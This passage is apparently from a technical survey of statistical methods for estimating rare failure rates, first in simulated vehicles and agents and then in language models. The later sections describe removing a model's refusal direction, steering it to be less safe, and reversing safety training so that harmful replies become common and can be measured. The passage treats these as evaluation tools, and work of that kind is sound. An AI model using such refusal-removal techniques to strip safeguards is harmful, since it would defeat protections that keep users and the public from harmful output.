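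Larger budgets shrink the third term, but the second term also uses a conservative constant. Even with a very large budget, targeting must reduce the variance by a factor of about 2.7 before the weighted bound can be tighter than the ordinary one at 95% confidence. In the two-mode example, the best targeted share reduces the variance by a factor of only 1.75.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated car that must brake to avoid hitting the car in front. They started with a set of speeds and distances that should be safe if the car can brake at 8 m/s². They simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s², so some of the supposedly safe starting points led to a collision. These points lay in a small region near the edge of the set, which a learned model marked. From 100 million plain simulations, they estimated the true collision rate at 0.845%.

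As the number of tests n grew, the gap between the weighted bound and this rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the ordinary bound under plain sampling. Ten times as many tests would cut the gap to about a tenth instead of about a third. The targeted share made almost no difference.

The gap can't keep shrinking this fast. Even if the marked region matches the failure set perfectly, the defensive share keeps the variance above zero, at about p²(1 − a)/a. In a long enough run, the second term dominates and the gap shrinks as 1/√n again, though it can still be much smaller than with plain sampling.

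The researchers' other test was harder for the learned model. A simulated drone with 12 state variables had to rise above 0.92 meters within a second and stay below 1.5 meters for five seconds. The marked region missed some failures, and the researchers chose a targeted share of 15%. With a million tests and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary bound was 1.43%. The true rate was about 1.37%.

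Both systems fail about once in a hundred runs, so a few thousand plain tests would have revealed dozens of failures. The experiments show that weighting can tighten a bound, but they don't include failures too rare to find with plain sampling. The method also needs extra simulations beforehand to locate the failure region.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, the safety-certification company that employs one of the researchers, adds that the simulator has to resemble the real system closely enough and that the use distribution has to be appropriate. An error in the use distribution P affects every importance weight. If the marked region in the two-mode example makes up 1% of use instead of the assumed 0.5%, and the model still fails there 2% of the time, the weighted estimate of mode A's failure rate will be half the true rate, and running more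 tests won't correct it.

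## When a learned severity model chooses the tests

Someone has to decide which cases a biased sampler should favor. People can mark the dangers they already know about. To look for others, a team can train a severity model, which predicts from the test case alone how likely the system is to fail on it. The team then runs the system mainly on cases with high scores. Scoring a case usually takes far less computing than running it, so the team can score millions of cases to choose a few thousand tests. But training the model requires examples of failures, and a team that already had plenty would have little need for the model.

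### Learning from weaker versions of the system

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found a way around this shortage. They tested simulated agents that drove a car around random tracks or kept a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose. A typical humanoid agent finished training after about 300,000 episodes (complete runs) and then fell once in every 110,000. Collecting even a hundred failures would have taken about 11 million episodes.

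Earlier in training, though, the agents had failed much more often, and the researchers could reuse those records. They trained a neural network to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew 1,000 starting conditions for the car, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran only the one with the highest score. They repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median results for five agents of each kind:

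| | Simulated car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time with plain sampling | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

A simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid, and it found none for one agent. An agent can learn to handle the exact cases it once failed and still fail on others.

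The predictor works only if weaker and finished agents fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent version θ. The same conditions are then hardest for every version, so the network can learn g from weak agents. An error in h multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. That could easily happen, because training removes the failures an agent meets most often. For example, a car that crashes at every sharp bend early in training may never reach the speed at which it would crash on a long straight.

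### Sampling by the square root of the score

To estimate the failure rate, testers also need importance weights and a sampler that keeps the variance low. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because testers choose the start but not the random events that follow. The variance of the weighted estimate depends on the sum of P(x)² f(x)/Q(x) over all starting conditions, and the sampler that minimizes it is

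Q(x) ∝ P(x) × √f(x).

A condition that fails 1% of the time therefore gets a tenth as many tests, relative to its share of use, as one that always fails. If testers sampled in proportion to f instead, it would get a hundredth as many, and each of its failures would have 100 times the weight of a failure in the other condition, rather than ten times. In practice, testers use the predicted f in place of the true one. They draw a case from P, keep it with probability √f, and otherwise discard it and draw again.

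Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes they needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. They needed 750 episodes with the predictor instead of 11,000 with plain sampling for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent. Plain sampling found no failures in 36 of them, which left those versions tied. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by plain sampling.

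### Right on average, too low in almost every run

According to Uesato and colleagues, the choice of predictor affects the estimate's efficiency but not its correctness, as long as the scores stay above some positive minimum. They also warn that if the predictor scores some failing cases too low, an estimate from a limited number of tests will often be below the true rate. Both are true because "correct" here means only that the estimate is unbiased.

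Suppose a severity model gives 1% of cases a score of 1%, and those cases do fail 1% of the time. They produce one failure in 10,000 uses. The model scores every other case at one in a trillion, but those cases contain a second failure mode that also occurs once in 10,000 uses. The true failure rate is therefore 0.02%. The square roots of the two scores are 0.1 and one in a million, so only about five of 5,000 tests come from the low-scoring cases. The team can then get two very different results:

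- In 1,999 evaluations out of 2,000, none of those five tests fails. The team sees about 50 failures, all from the first mode, and estimates a failure rate of 0.01%, with a calculated standard error of 14% of the estimate.
- In the remaining evaluation, one of the five tests fails. That failure has a weight of about 1,000, and the estimate jumps to 20%, a thousand times the true rate.

The average estimate over all 2,000 evaluations is 0.02%, as the theory predicts. But a team runs its evaluation once, and it will almost certainly report half the true rate, with a margin of error that excludes the true rate. On average, plain sampling would produce one failure from the second mode in every 10,000 tests, while this sampler would produce one in every ten million. An error in the predictor only reduces efficiency, but the reduction can be so large that no practical test budget gives a usable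 answer.

If the team raises every score below one in a million to that value, about half of the tests come from the low-scoring cases, and the chance of missing the second mode falls from 99.95% to 78%. That is still higher than the 61% chance under plain sampling. A defensive mixture gives the same kind of protection more directly, by drawing a fixed share of tests from P.

Uesato and colleagues give two reasons to expect less trouble in practice. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to score cases too high, and their humanoid predictor gives higher scores to cases unlike its training data. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the predictor and using the plain estimate if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many tests as plain sampling alone. But if plain sampling finds no failures, the testers have only the weighted estimate and nothing to check it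 against.

In these experiments, the predictors covered the failures well. The researchers could tell because they had measured the true failure rates with 5 million plain episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. A team that could run such a check on its own system would learn the failure rate from the check itself and wouldn't need a predictor to estimate it.

### What it costs to check the model's recall

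A severity model's recall is the share of failures during use that it marks as dangerous. Let S be the set of cases it scores as safe. To rely on the model, a team has to show that failures in S occur in at most a small share u of all uses.

Tests outside S can't show this, however many the team runs. If S makes up a share s of use, and k tests drawn from it produce no failures, the rule of three bounds the failure rate within S at 3/k. Failures in S then make up at most 3s/k of all use. Setting this equal to u gives

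k ≈ 3s/u.

When the model marks only a small part of use as dangerous, s is close to 1, and the requirement is about 3/u clean tests, the same number plain sampling would need to bound the whole failure rate at u.

Choosing more carefully which cases in S to test helps only if the team knows something about where failures lie. Suppose each case in S fails independently with a probability slightly above u/s. Then k tests all pass with probability about (1 − u/s)ᵏ, whichever cases the team picks. If k is well below 3s/u, that probability is more than 5%, so a team that always reported a bound of u after so few clean tests would be wrong too often.

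Checking recall can take even more tests than answering the original question. Suppose the team somehow knows that failures in the marked cases occur exactly once in a million uses. To show that recall is at least 50%, it must show that failures in S occur at most once in a million uses, which takes about 3 million tests without a failure. To show that recall is at least 90%, it must show that failures in S occur at most once in 9 million uses, which takes about 27 million.

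The team could instead collect failures by plain sampling and count how many the model marks. If it marks all of 29 failures, recall is at least 90% with 95% confidence, because a model with 90% recall would mark all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). But if one test in a million fails, collecting 29 failures takes about 29 million tests.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) presents a warning system designed to catch a chosen share of dangerous situations. It faced the same shortage, because examples of unsafe situations can be very expensive to collect. In its simplest form, conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold at the lowest score among the known failures. With 19 known failures, the next failure is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and going unnoticed.

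That 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 failures a team might have collected. The threshold from any one set has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of missing more than 5% of failures. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found this pattern in experiments, where conformal predictors met the required error rate on average but many individual ones didn't. To be 95% sure that a single threshold misses no more than 5% of failures, a team needs 59 known failures, the same number as in Wilks's formula.

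*Activized Learning* (2011) notes that a program that chooses its own examples may need far fewer labels to learn a concept than to verify that it has done so. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε can range from about log(1/ε) to about 1/ε, depending on the problem.

For example, if a car is safe below some speed and fails above it, testers can halve the uncertain range with each test and locate that speed to within a millionth of the original range in 20 tests. If the car might also fail in a band of lower speeds a millionth of the range wide, finding that band could take about a million tests. The halving search needs so few tests only because it assumes a shape for the failure set, and the same is true of the methods that follow.

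### Safe tests that clear milder cases

Deep-PrAE, the method of Arief and colleagues, extends the speed example to many inputs. It assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a case fails, every case at least as extreme on every input also fails. A single safe test therefore shows that all cases milder on every input are safe too. For example, if a car stops in time when the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² on a wet road, it will also stop in time for gentler braking on a drier road.

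The boxes from all the safe tests form a region with no failures. Any point outside that region might fail, so the total probability outside it is an upper bound on the failure rate. A model that classifies everything outside the boxes as dangerous has no false negatives, so its recall is 100%.

The boxes have a jagged outer edge, and the importance sampler needs a separate component for each important corner. To reduce the number of corners, the researchers train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary. They then adjust its threshold until every case it classes as safe lies inside the boxes, which preserves the guarantee. Finally, they use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the region that might fail. This step needs no further runs of the system, because the program only checks which side of the boundary each case is on.

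The first experiment used two inputs and a failure set with two separate most-likely points. One of the failure rates was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. A cross-entropy sampler with a single bell curve found only one of the two points, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although its calculated error was usually below 5%. Deep-PrAE learned its boundary from 10,000 samples drawn by the same sampler, but its upper and lower bounds still contained the true failure rate. The boxes alone also gave a valid upper bound, but it was up to 100 times higher.

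In the second experiment, an automated car followed a human-driven one for 60 seconds while the car in front changed its acceleration at random every four seconds. The neural network reduced the boxes' 5,644 important corners to 42. The researchers calculate that 1,000 simulated drives, or about 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million. Plain sampling would take 3.7 months. But plain sampling found no crashes in this experiment, so the researchers had no true rate to compare their bounds with. They describe the task as only close to monotone, which means the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

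Many dangers aren't monotone. A pedestrian who walks quickly may be across the road before the car arrives, while a slower one is still in its path. If testers assume that faster pedestrians are always in more danger, one safe test with the quick pedestrian would also clear the slower one, and the "upper bound" could be too low. Testers can disprove the assumption by finding a failure that is milder than some safe case. To confirm it without other evidence, they would have to search the cleared boxes, which would take the full 3/u tests. For a chat model, it is hard even to define when one prompt is more extreme than another in every respect.

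### Samplers that assume smooth severity

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that interpolates between measured values and gives wider margins of error farther from them. When testers use one as a severity model, they assume that similar cases have similar severity. They also need each test to produce a numerical severity, not just a pass or fail. Harmless tests then become informative, because rising severity points toward a failure that no test has reached.

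Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, refit a learned severity model after every batch of tests. They draw part of the next batch from the region where the model predicts failures and the rest from P. The share from P in round j is 0.3/j^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so it shrinks toward zero, but slowly enough that the total number of tests drawn from P grows without limit. An earlier Gaussian-process sampler did not reserve a share of tests for P, and Renganathan and Booth explain that it could miss an isolated failure region if its first tests were too similar.

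They tried their method on a mathematical function with two inputs and four failure regions. The five starting tests missed three of the regions, but the sampler had found all four after 45 tests. The estimated failure rate settled after about 100 tests when the true rate was 0.2%, and after about 200 when it was 0.009%. The method also needed fewer than 100 tests to estimate a failure rate of about 5 in a million for a steel shaft with five uncertain inputs.

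These results depend heavily on smoothness, because the guarantee that the sampler won't miss a region holds only in the long run. With γ at 0.5 and five tests per round, the first 100 rounds include about 28 exploratory tests. If the model's predictions don't point to a failure that occurs in 0.1% of uses, there is a 97% chance that all of them miss it. Reaching 3,000 exploratory tests would take a million rounds, or 5 million tests in all. A sampler that always took 10% of its tests from P would need 30,000 tests in all.

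The experiments also included an estimator that Renganathan and Booth prove is unbiased, but its estimates were consistently too low for the function with four failure regions. A second version did better by combining many predictions that take little compute with a correction from the real tests.

Renganathan and Booth list the method's main limits. It scales poorly as the number of inputs grows, sudden jumps in severity may slow it down, and it doesn't directly handle discrete inputs such as words.

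### When predictions replace tests

A team can save more tests by using the model's predictions in the final estimate as well. It then counts a case as a failure if the model predicts one, without running the system. Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, prove that the average error of such an estimate is at most

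C × e^(2κ/(κ + 2)) + p̂ × √(χ²/N).

The first term is misclassification bias, which comes from cases the model puts on the wrong side of the failure threshold. Here, e is the model's typical error in predicting severity, κ is larger when fewer cases lie close to the threshold, and C is a constant. The second term is sampling noise, which depends on the model's predicted failure rate (p̂), the number of predictions (N), and the mismatch between the sampler and the predicted failure region (χ²).

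More predictions reduce only the noise. With enough of them, a team gets a very precise estimate of the failure rate the model predicts, which may differ from the system's actual rate. Reducing the bias requires a better model, and the bias can fall more slowly than the model's error. If κ is 1, the model's error has to fall by a factor of 32 to cut the first term by a factor of ten.

The bound is also weak where a model is most likely to be wrong. The error e is an average over the cases the sampler draws, so it can be small even if the model is badly wrong about cases the sampler almost never draws. Gao and Karniadakis therefore assume a limit on the importance weights. Drawing a share of the tests from P would guarantee such a limit, but their method doesn't do this.

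They tested the method on a function with four failure regions and a total failure rate of 1.21 in a million. Their program chose new tests close to the predicted boundary and unlike earlier tests. With about 190 real evaluations, its average estimate was within 2.4% of the true rate. When it chose new tests at random instead, it used about 210 evaluations and the average estimate was more than a third too low. Importance sampling without a severity model needed about 11,000 evaluations to get within 0.8%. But the researchers gave the sampler four components because they knew there were four failure regions, and testers of an unfamiliar system wouldn't know how many to use.

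### Borrowing failures from a cheaper system

A team may have a proxy, a cheaper system that fails in some of the same situations as the real one. A simulator can be a proxy for a physical robot. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses many proxy runs to adjust the predictions of a severity model trained on a few tests of the real system. The adjustment is larger where the proxy and the real system are more closely correlated. A coverage term favors cases unlike those already tested, and the method spreads each batch over several groups of similar cases.

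In one task, the researchers looked for errors by a vision system in KITTI, a collection of real driving images, and used a synthetic copy of the images as the proxy. With the same number of samples, adding the proxy raised the severity model's recall from 0.18 to 0.49. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Share of tests that found a failure | Share that found a severe failure | Coverage score |
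|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Without the proxy | 14% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Coverage term only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Without the coverage term or grouping | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |

The last version found the most failures but the fewest severe ones, and its failures were the most alike. A team that judged its sampler by the number of failures would have chosen that version. But the differences in severe failures are only a percentage point or two, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

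The benefit of a proxy depends on how well it matches the real system. The correlation between the two was about 0.5 in the KITTI task but only about 0.15 among failures in a driving-planning task, where the proxy helped little. Parashar and colleagues state that their method doesn't reduce the severity model's bias. Even after the improvement, the model missed half of the failures in KITTI, where failures were common enough to measure recall. The result doesn't show what recall would be for a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

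### Refitting the model on its own discoveries

Once the tests begin to find failures, a team will want to add them to the model's training data. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*. They trained a severity model on the failures of one agent and used it to choose 150,000 tests of another. Because failures were rare, they put equal numbers of failures and successes in each training batch. They retrained the model every 5,000 tests on the results so far.

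A fixed share of the tests came from the use distribution, and the rest came from cases that the model scored above 0.5. The table shows how the model's recall at that threshold changed in a pursuit game, a navigation game and a simulated walking task:

| | Pursuit | Navigation | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall before testing | 56% | 37% | 41% |
| After 150,000 tests, none from the use distribution | 10% | 40% | 4% |
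| After 150,000 tests, 20% from the use distribution | 24% | 51% | 27% |
| After 150,000 tests, 50% from the use distribution | 42% | 67% | 45% |
| After 150,000 tests, 70% from the use distribution | 52% | 70% | 53% |

When no tests came from the use distribution, recall fell sharply in two of the three tasks. The team never tested cases that the model scored as safe, so it never collected the failures that would have corrected those scores. Each round of training could then narrow the marked region further. As with the fuzzer AFL, earlier results changed what the sampler was likely to find next.

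Meanwhile, the testers' results would have seemed to improve. In the pursuit game, the hit rate (the share of marked cases that failed) rose from 6% to 35%, while the share of all failures that the model marked fell from 56% to 10%. A rising hit rate is therefore poor evidence that a severity model covers the failures.

Part of the drop in recall came from generally lower scores rather than a worse ranking of cases. The model's average precision, which measures the ranking across all thresholds, improved in all three tasks even without tests from the use distribution. Lowering the threshold can therefore preserve recall, but the model then marks many more harmless cases. In the pursuit game, with a threshold of 0.1 and 5% of tests from the use distribution, recall reached 94%, but only 3.5% of the marked cases failed.

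Yang and colleagues also tried a more limited form of learning. They combined three severity models and used the test results, corrected with importance weights, to change only how much each model counted. With 5% of tests from the use distribution, recall rose in all three tasks, from 64% to 71%, from 62% to 80% and from 42% to 61%. The trial favored the method because one of the three models had been trained on the agent under test.

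If 20% of the 150,000 tests come from the use distribution, those 30,000 tests have a 95% chance of catching a given failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, even if no severity model predicts it. To measure recall, the researchers collected 200,000 labeled cases from the agent, more than the whole test budget. A set of that size would have an 82% chance of containing no example of a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

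## Measured performance on rare failures of language models

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the exact probability of that reply. Testers can therefore draw replies from a less safe version of a model, in which failures are common, and calculate how much less often the original would write the same text. Researchers have used this idea and several others to estimate failure rates that would take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure by plain sampling. Most of these methods estimate how often a model fails on one prompt, not across all of its use.

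### Rare inputs to very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models with only one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the input was random. It was a string of random tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) of these inputs to measure how often a model output particular tokens, and picked target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each method for estimating these rates a budget of 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs, in which plain sampling would usually not produce the target token at all.

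Two of the methods used importance sampling that favored inputs that raised the target token's score. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for an input that produced the target. One of these split each activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them across inputs, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4 billion synthetic ones.

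Importance sampling tended to give the best estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that fails. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, no matter how common failures are.

### Sampling from a steered model

A chat model can give a bad reply to the same prompt only rarely. Angell and colleagues gave five small models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote only its most probable reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it wrote 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

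To estimate such rates with fewer replies, the researchers used activation steering to make each model less safe. They compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it while the model wrote. They then estimated the original model's failure rate from the steered model's replies, using importance weights calculated from each reply's probability under the two models.

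Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but they are less like the ones the original model would write. The researchers therefore used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. They then needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than brute-force sampling to get matching estimates, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for invented facts and excessive agreement with the user. It needs access to the model's internals, and the steered model must be reasonably likely to write the same kinds of failure as the original.

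### Why weights over long replies become extreme

Small differences between two models multiply over a long reply. Suppose that at every token there are two harmless ways to continue. The steered model picks each half the time, while the original picks one of them 55% of the time. Each token then multiplies the reply's weight by 1.1 (0.55/0.5) or 0.9 (0.45/0.5). The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.01 per token, so 1,000 replies of T tokens are worth only about 1,000/1.01ᵀ unweighted ones:

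| Length of reply | Typical weight | What 1,000 replies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 905 |
| 100 tokens | 0.61 | 370 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.007 | Less than 1 |

A typical 1,000-token reply from the original model contains its favored option about 550 times and has a weight of about 150. The steered model uses that option at least 550 times in only about one of every 1,150 replies. A run of 1,000 replies may therefore contain none of these high-weight replies, and one that does appear can dominate the estimate.

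Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by steering only the first part of a reply and letting the original model finish it. The later tokens then have the same probability under both models, so they don't change the weight. If the switch comes after ten tokens, a 1,000-token reply has the same spread of weights as a ten-token one. This works best when the opening words largely determine whether the model complies.

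They also mix the two models' probabilities at every token. This resembles a defensive mixture but limits the weights much less tightly. With an equal mix, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 2, but 100 tokens can multiply it by up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If they instead chose one of the two models at random for each entire reply, no reply could have a weight above 2.

### Training a sampler

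In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to produce the failure more often. The training signal gives partial credit for getting closer to the failure, so training can start without any examples of it. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, and the program adjusts this penalty based on how unequal the weights are.

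Tests of the method covered more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, including the computing used for training. After training, estimates from 128 GPT-2 replies fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate in 95% of repeated runs, on average. That margin is wide, but plain sampling with 128 replies would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

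The method depends on a training signal that points toward the failure. Such a signal is easy to write for a particular token, because the model already calculates the token's probability. It is much harder to write for an event such as an agent deleting important data through a combination of tool calls.

### Extending a line from less safe models

Testers can avoid importance weights by measuring how the failure rate changes between a less safe model and the original. Pernice and Aranguri describe this method, logit path extrapolation, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). Logits are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Testers mix the logits of the original model with those of a version whose refusal direction has been removed, measure the failure rate at several mixtures, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate. If the mixed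 model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time when the original's share is 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the line predicts a rate of one in 100,000 for the original model, at 1.0.

One test of logit path extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B and 200 requests from HarmBench. The requests that the model refused 100 times out of 100 were divided into two groups by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs.

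This test measures how well the method ranks prompts, not how accurately it estimates their failure rates. If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking would be the same. The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the sampler drew replies from the fully altered model, without the tuning Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights manageable.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured the accuracy of the rates themselves. Their method compares a model before and after safety training, and proceeds in three steps:

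1. Amplify the failure by reversing the change that safety training made to the token probabilities. At a strength of −1, the result is the safety-trained model, and at 0 it is the earlier one. Higher strengths go beyond the earlier model.
2. Draw replies at many strengths without labeling them, and measure how far they depart from those of the earlier model. This helps locate a strength at which failures are common but their rate is still rising steadily on a logarithmic scale.
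3. Label about 1,000 replies at that strength, and use them to estimate both the failure rate and its slope.

The slope depends only on the failing replies. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope of their log-probabilities, weighted by how often each reply occurs. The researchers can calculate how each sampled reply's probability would change with strength, so they don't need to label replies at a second strength.

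In the main example, the model should compare two secret tokens without leaking information through timing. At a strength of 4.5, it wrote an insecure comparison in 124 of 1,024 replies, or 12%. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the safety-trained model, 5.5 units away, would be 12% × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of 2.3.

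On coding tasks, 37 of 41 estimated failure rates for versions of Qwen3-8B were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. In a related comparison, 1,024 plain runs per target found no failures for 30 of 49 targets.

The method reduces the number of replies that need labels more than the number that must be generated. To estimate 29 rates on short expressions, the researchers generated about 50,000 replies and labeled about 14,000 of them. This saving is useful if people or an expensive model must label the replies, but it matters less when a simple program can check them, as in these tasks.

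### When the altered model fails differently

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance weights to the replies they had used for extrapolation, so the two approaches can be compared directly. Weighting worked well on short expressions, where each failure had essentially one form. A weighted sampler tuned on labeled replies was off by a median factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but needed about four times as many labels.

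On longer functions, which could fail in several ways, the results depended on whether the amplified model wrote the same failing programs as the target model. The table shows four of the twelve cases. Coverage is the share of directly sampled failures whose program also appeared among the amplified model's failures. The last two columns divide each estimate by the directly measured rate, so 1 means the estimate equals the measured rate.

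| Directly measured rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Weighting the same replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.1 |

In the first case, a separately tuned importance sampler estimated the failure rate at 0.016 times the measured rate. The two weighted estimates therefore agreed closely, although both were more than 60 times too low. Testers wouldn't have noticed the error from the weighted results, because they can calculate coverage only after direct sampling has found the failures.

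Extreme weights appeared even in short replies. One experiment limited replies to 48 tokens and moved the sampler further from the target model. At two units beyond the chosen strength, a single token sequence supplied 99.1% of one estimate. At three units, that sequence didn't appear, and the estimate was 283 times too low. The median error across all 35 targets was still only a factor of 1.33.

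Extrapolation is less affected by missing failures, but it assumes a straight-line trend. When the researchers labeled replies just one unit above the chosen strength, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three, because the failure rate was already leveling off.

### Copying promising partial replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts weighted ensemble sampling from molecular simulations. The method doesn't require a less safe model or a straight-line fit. The original model writes many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, a program groups similar partial replies, copies some from the groups with few members and discards some from the groups with many.

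For example, suppose 1,000 partial replies each start with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them look risky. The program could replace these ten with 500 copies and reduce the other 990 to 500. The ten had a total weight of 1%, so each copy gets 1%/500, or 1/50,000. If three of the copies turn into harmful replies and none of the other replies do, the estimated failure rate is 3/50,000, or 0.006%.

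The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups, because copying and discarding preserve each group's total weight. But copies share an opening, so their outcomes are correlated, and bad grouping can make the method worse than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues group partial replies by the model's internal activations at first, because a reply's first few words may not yet look harmful, and by a harm score later.

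The test used a small story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation of one prompt about 1.2 times in 100,000. With 14,336 stories per estimate, the standard deviation of a plain estimate would be about 2.9 in 100,000. The best version of the method reduced this to 2.0 in 100,000, which is equivalent to using about 2.2 times as many plain samples. Three alternatives did worse than plain sampling in this test. Grouping stories only by harm score was equivalent to using 0.38 times as many plain samples, and random grouping to using 0.18 times as many. By the same calculation, the steered sampler from Angell and colleagues was equivalent to using about 0.6 times as many.

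A single estimate was typically off by more than the reference rate itself, although the average of 40 estimates, which the paper emphasizes, was within a few percent of that rate. The reference rate was also uncertain, because it was based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

Other tests used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 replies per estimate. The failure rates for three categories of request were 0.25%, 2.6% and 3.8%. Plain sampling with the same budget would have found about 3, 27 and 39 failures, so these tests provide little evidence about much rarer failures.

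This method lets testers reuse the replies if they later broaden the definition of failure. In one test, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. The steered sampler had concentrated on the old failures, so its estimate for the new definition was 58% off. The weighted ensemble's estimates were 1% to 2% off when it grouped stories partly by activations, and 14% off when it used only the harm score.

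### Learning which inputs fail

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looks for failure-prone inputs instead of rare replies. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%. The paper turns grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, on which strong models make few mistakes, into templates with changeable names and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions.

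Failures often clustered on one input value. In a juggling problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers used the cross-entropy method to learn which values caused failures, then sampled those values more often, using a defensive mixture and importance weights. This requires only the model's answers and a known distribution of inputs.

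The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. The median over the 17 pairs of model and template in the same results was about 4.6, and one pair showed no saving. These figures are for answers chosen by majority vote over 16 or 24 attempts, which removes scattered errors and leaves systematic ones. With only four or eight attempts per vote, the median was about 2. The researchers count each vote as one run, although it requires many answers.

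They also left out pairs with too few failures to measure. Testers would most want help with those cases, but the method can't start without a failure to learn from. If the search runs ten rounds of 10,000 inputs and one input in a million fails, there is a 90% chance that it finds no failures and the sampler never changes.

### Comparing the savings

The table compares the savings over plain sampling. The last column shows the failure rates at which researchers could check their results.

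| Method | Access needed | Measured saving | Rates checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered model (Angell and colleagues) | Internals, plus examples for steering | 10 to 20 times fewer replies | About 1 in 10,000 and above |
| Trained sampler (Yang and colleagues) | Internals, plus a training signal | Over 800 times less computing on average, for the rarest token events | Down to 1 in a billion |
| Logit path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Logits of the model and an unsafe variant | Up to 30 times fewer runs to rank prompts | About 1 in 100,000 and above |
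| Amplify, Locate, Estimate (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities before and after safety training | About 1,000 labels instead of up to hundreds of thousands | Down to a few in 100,000 |
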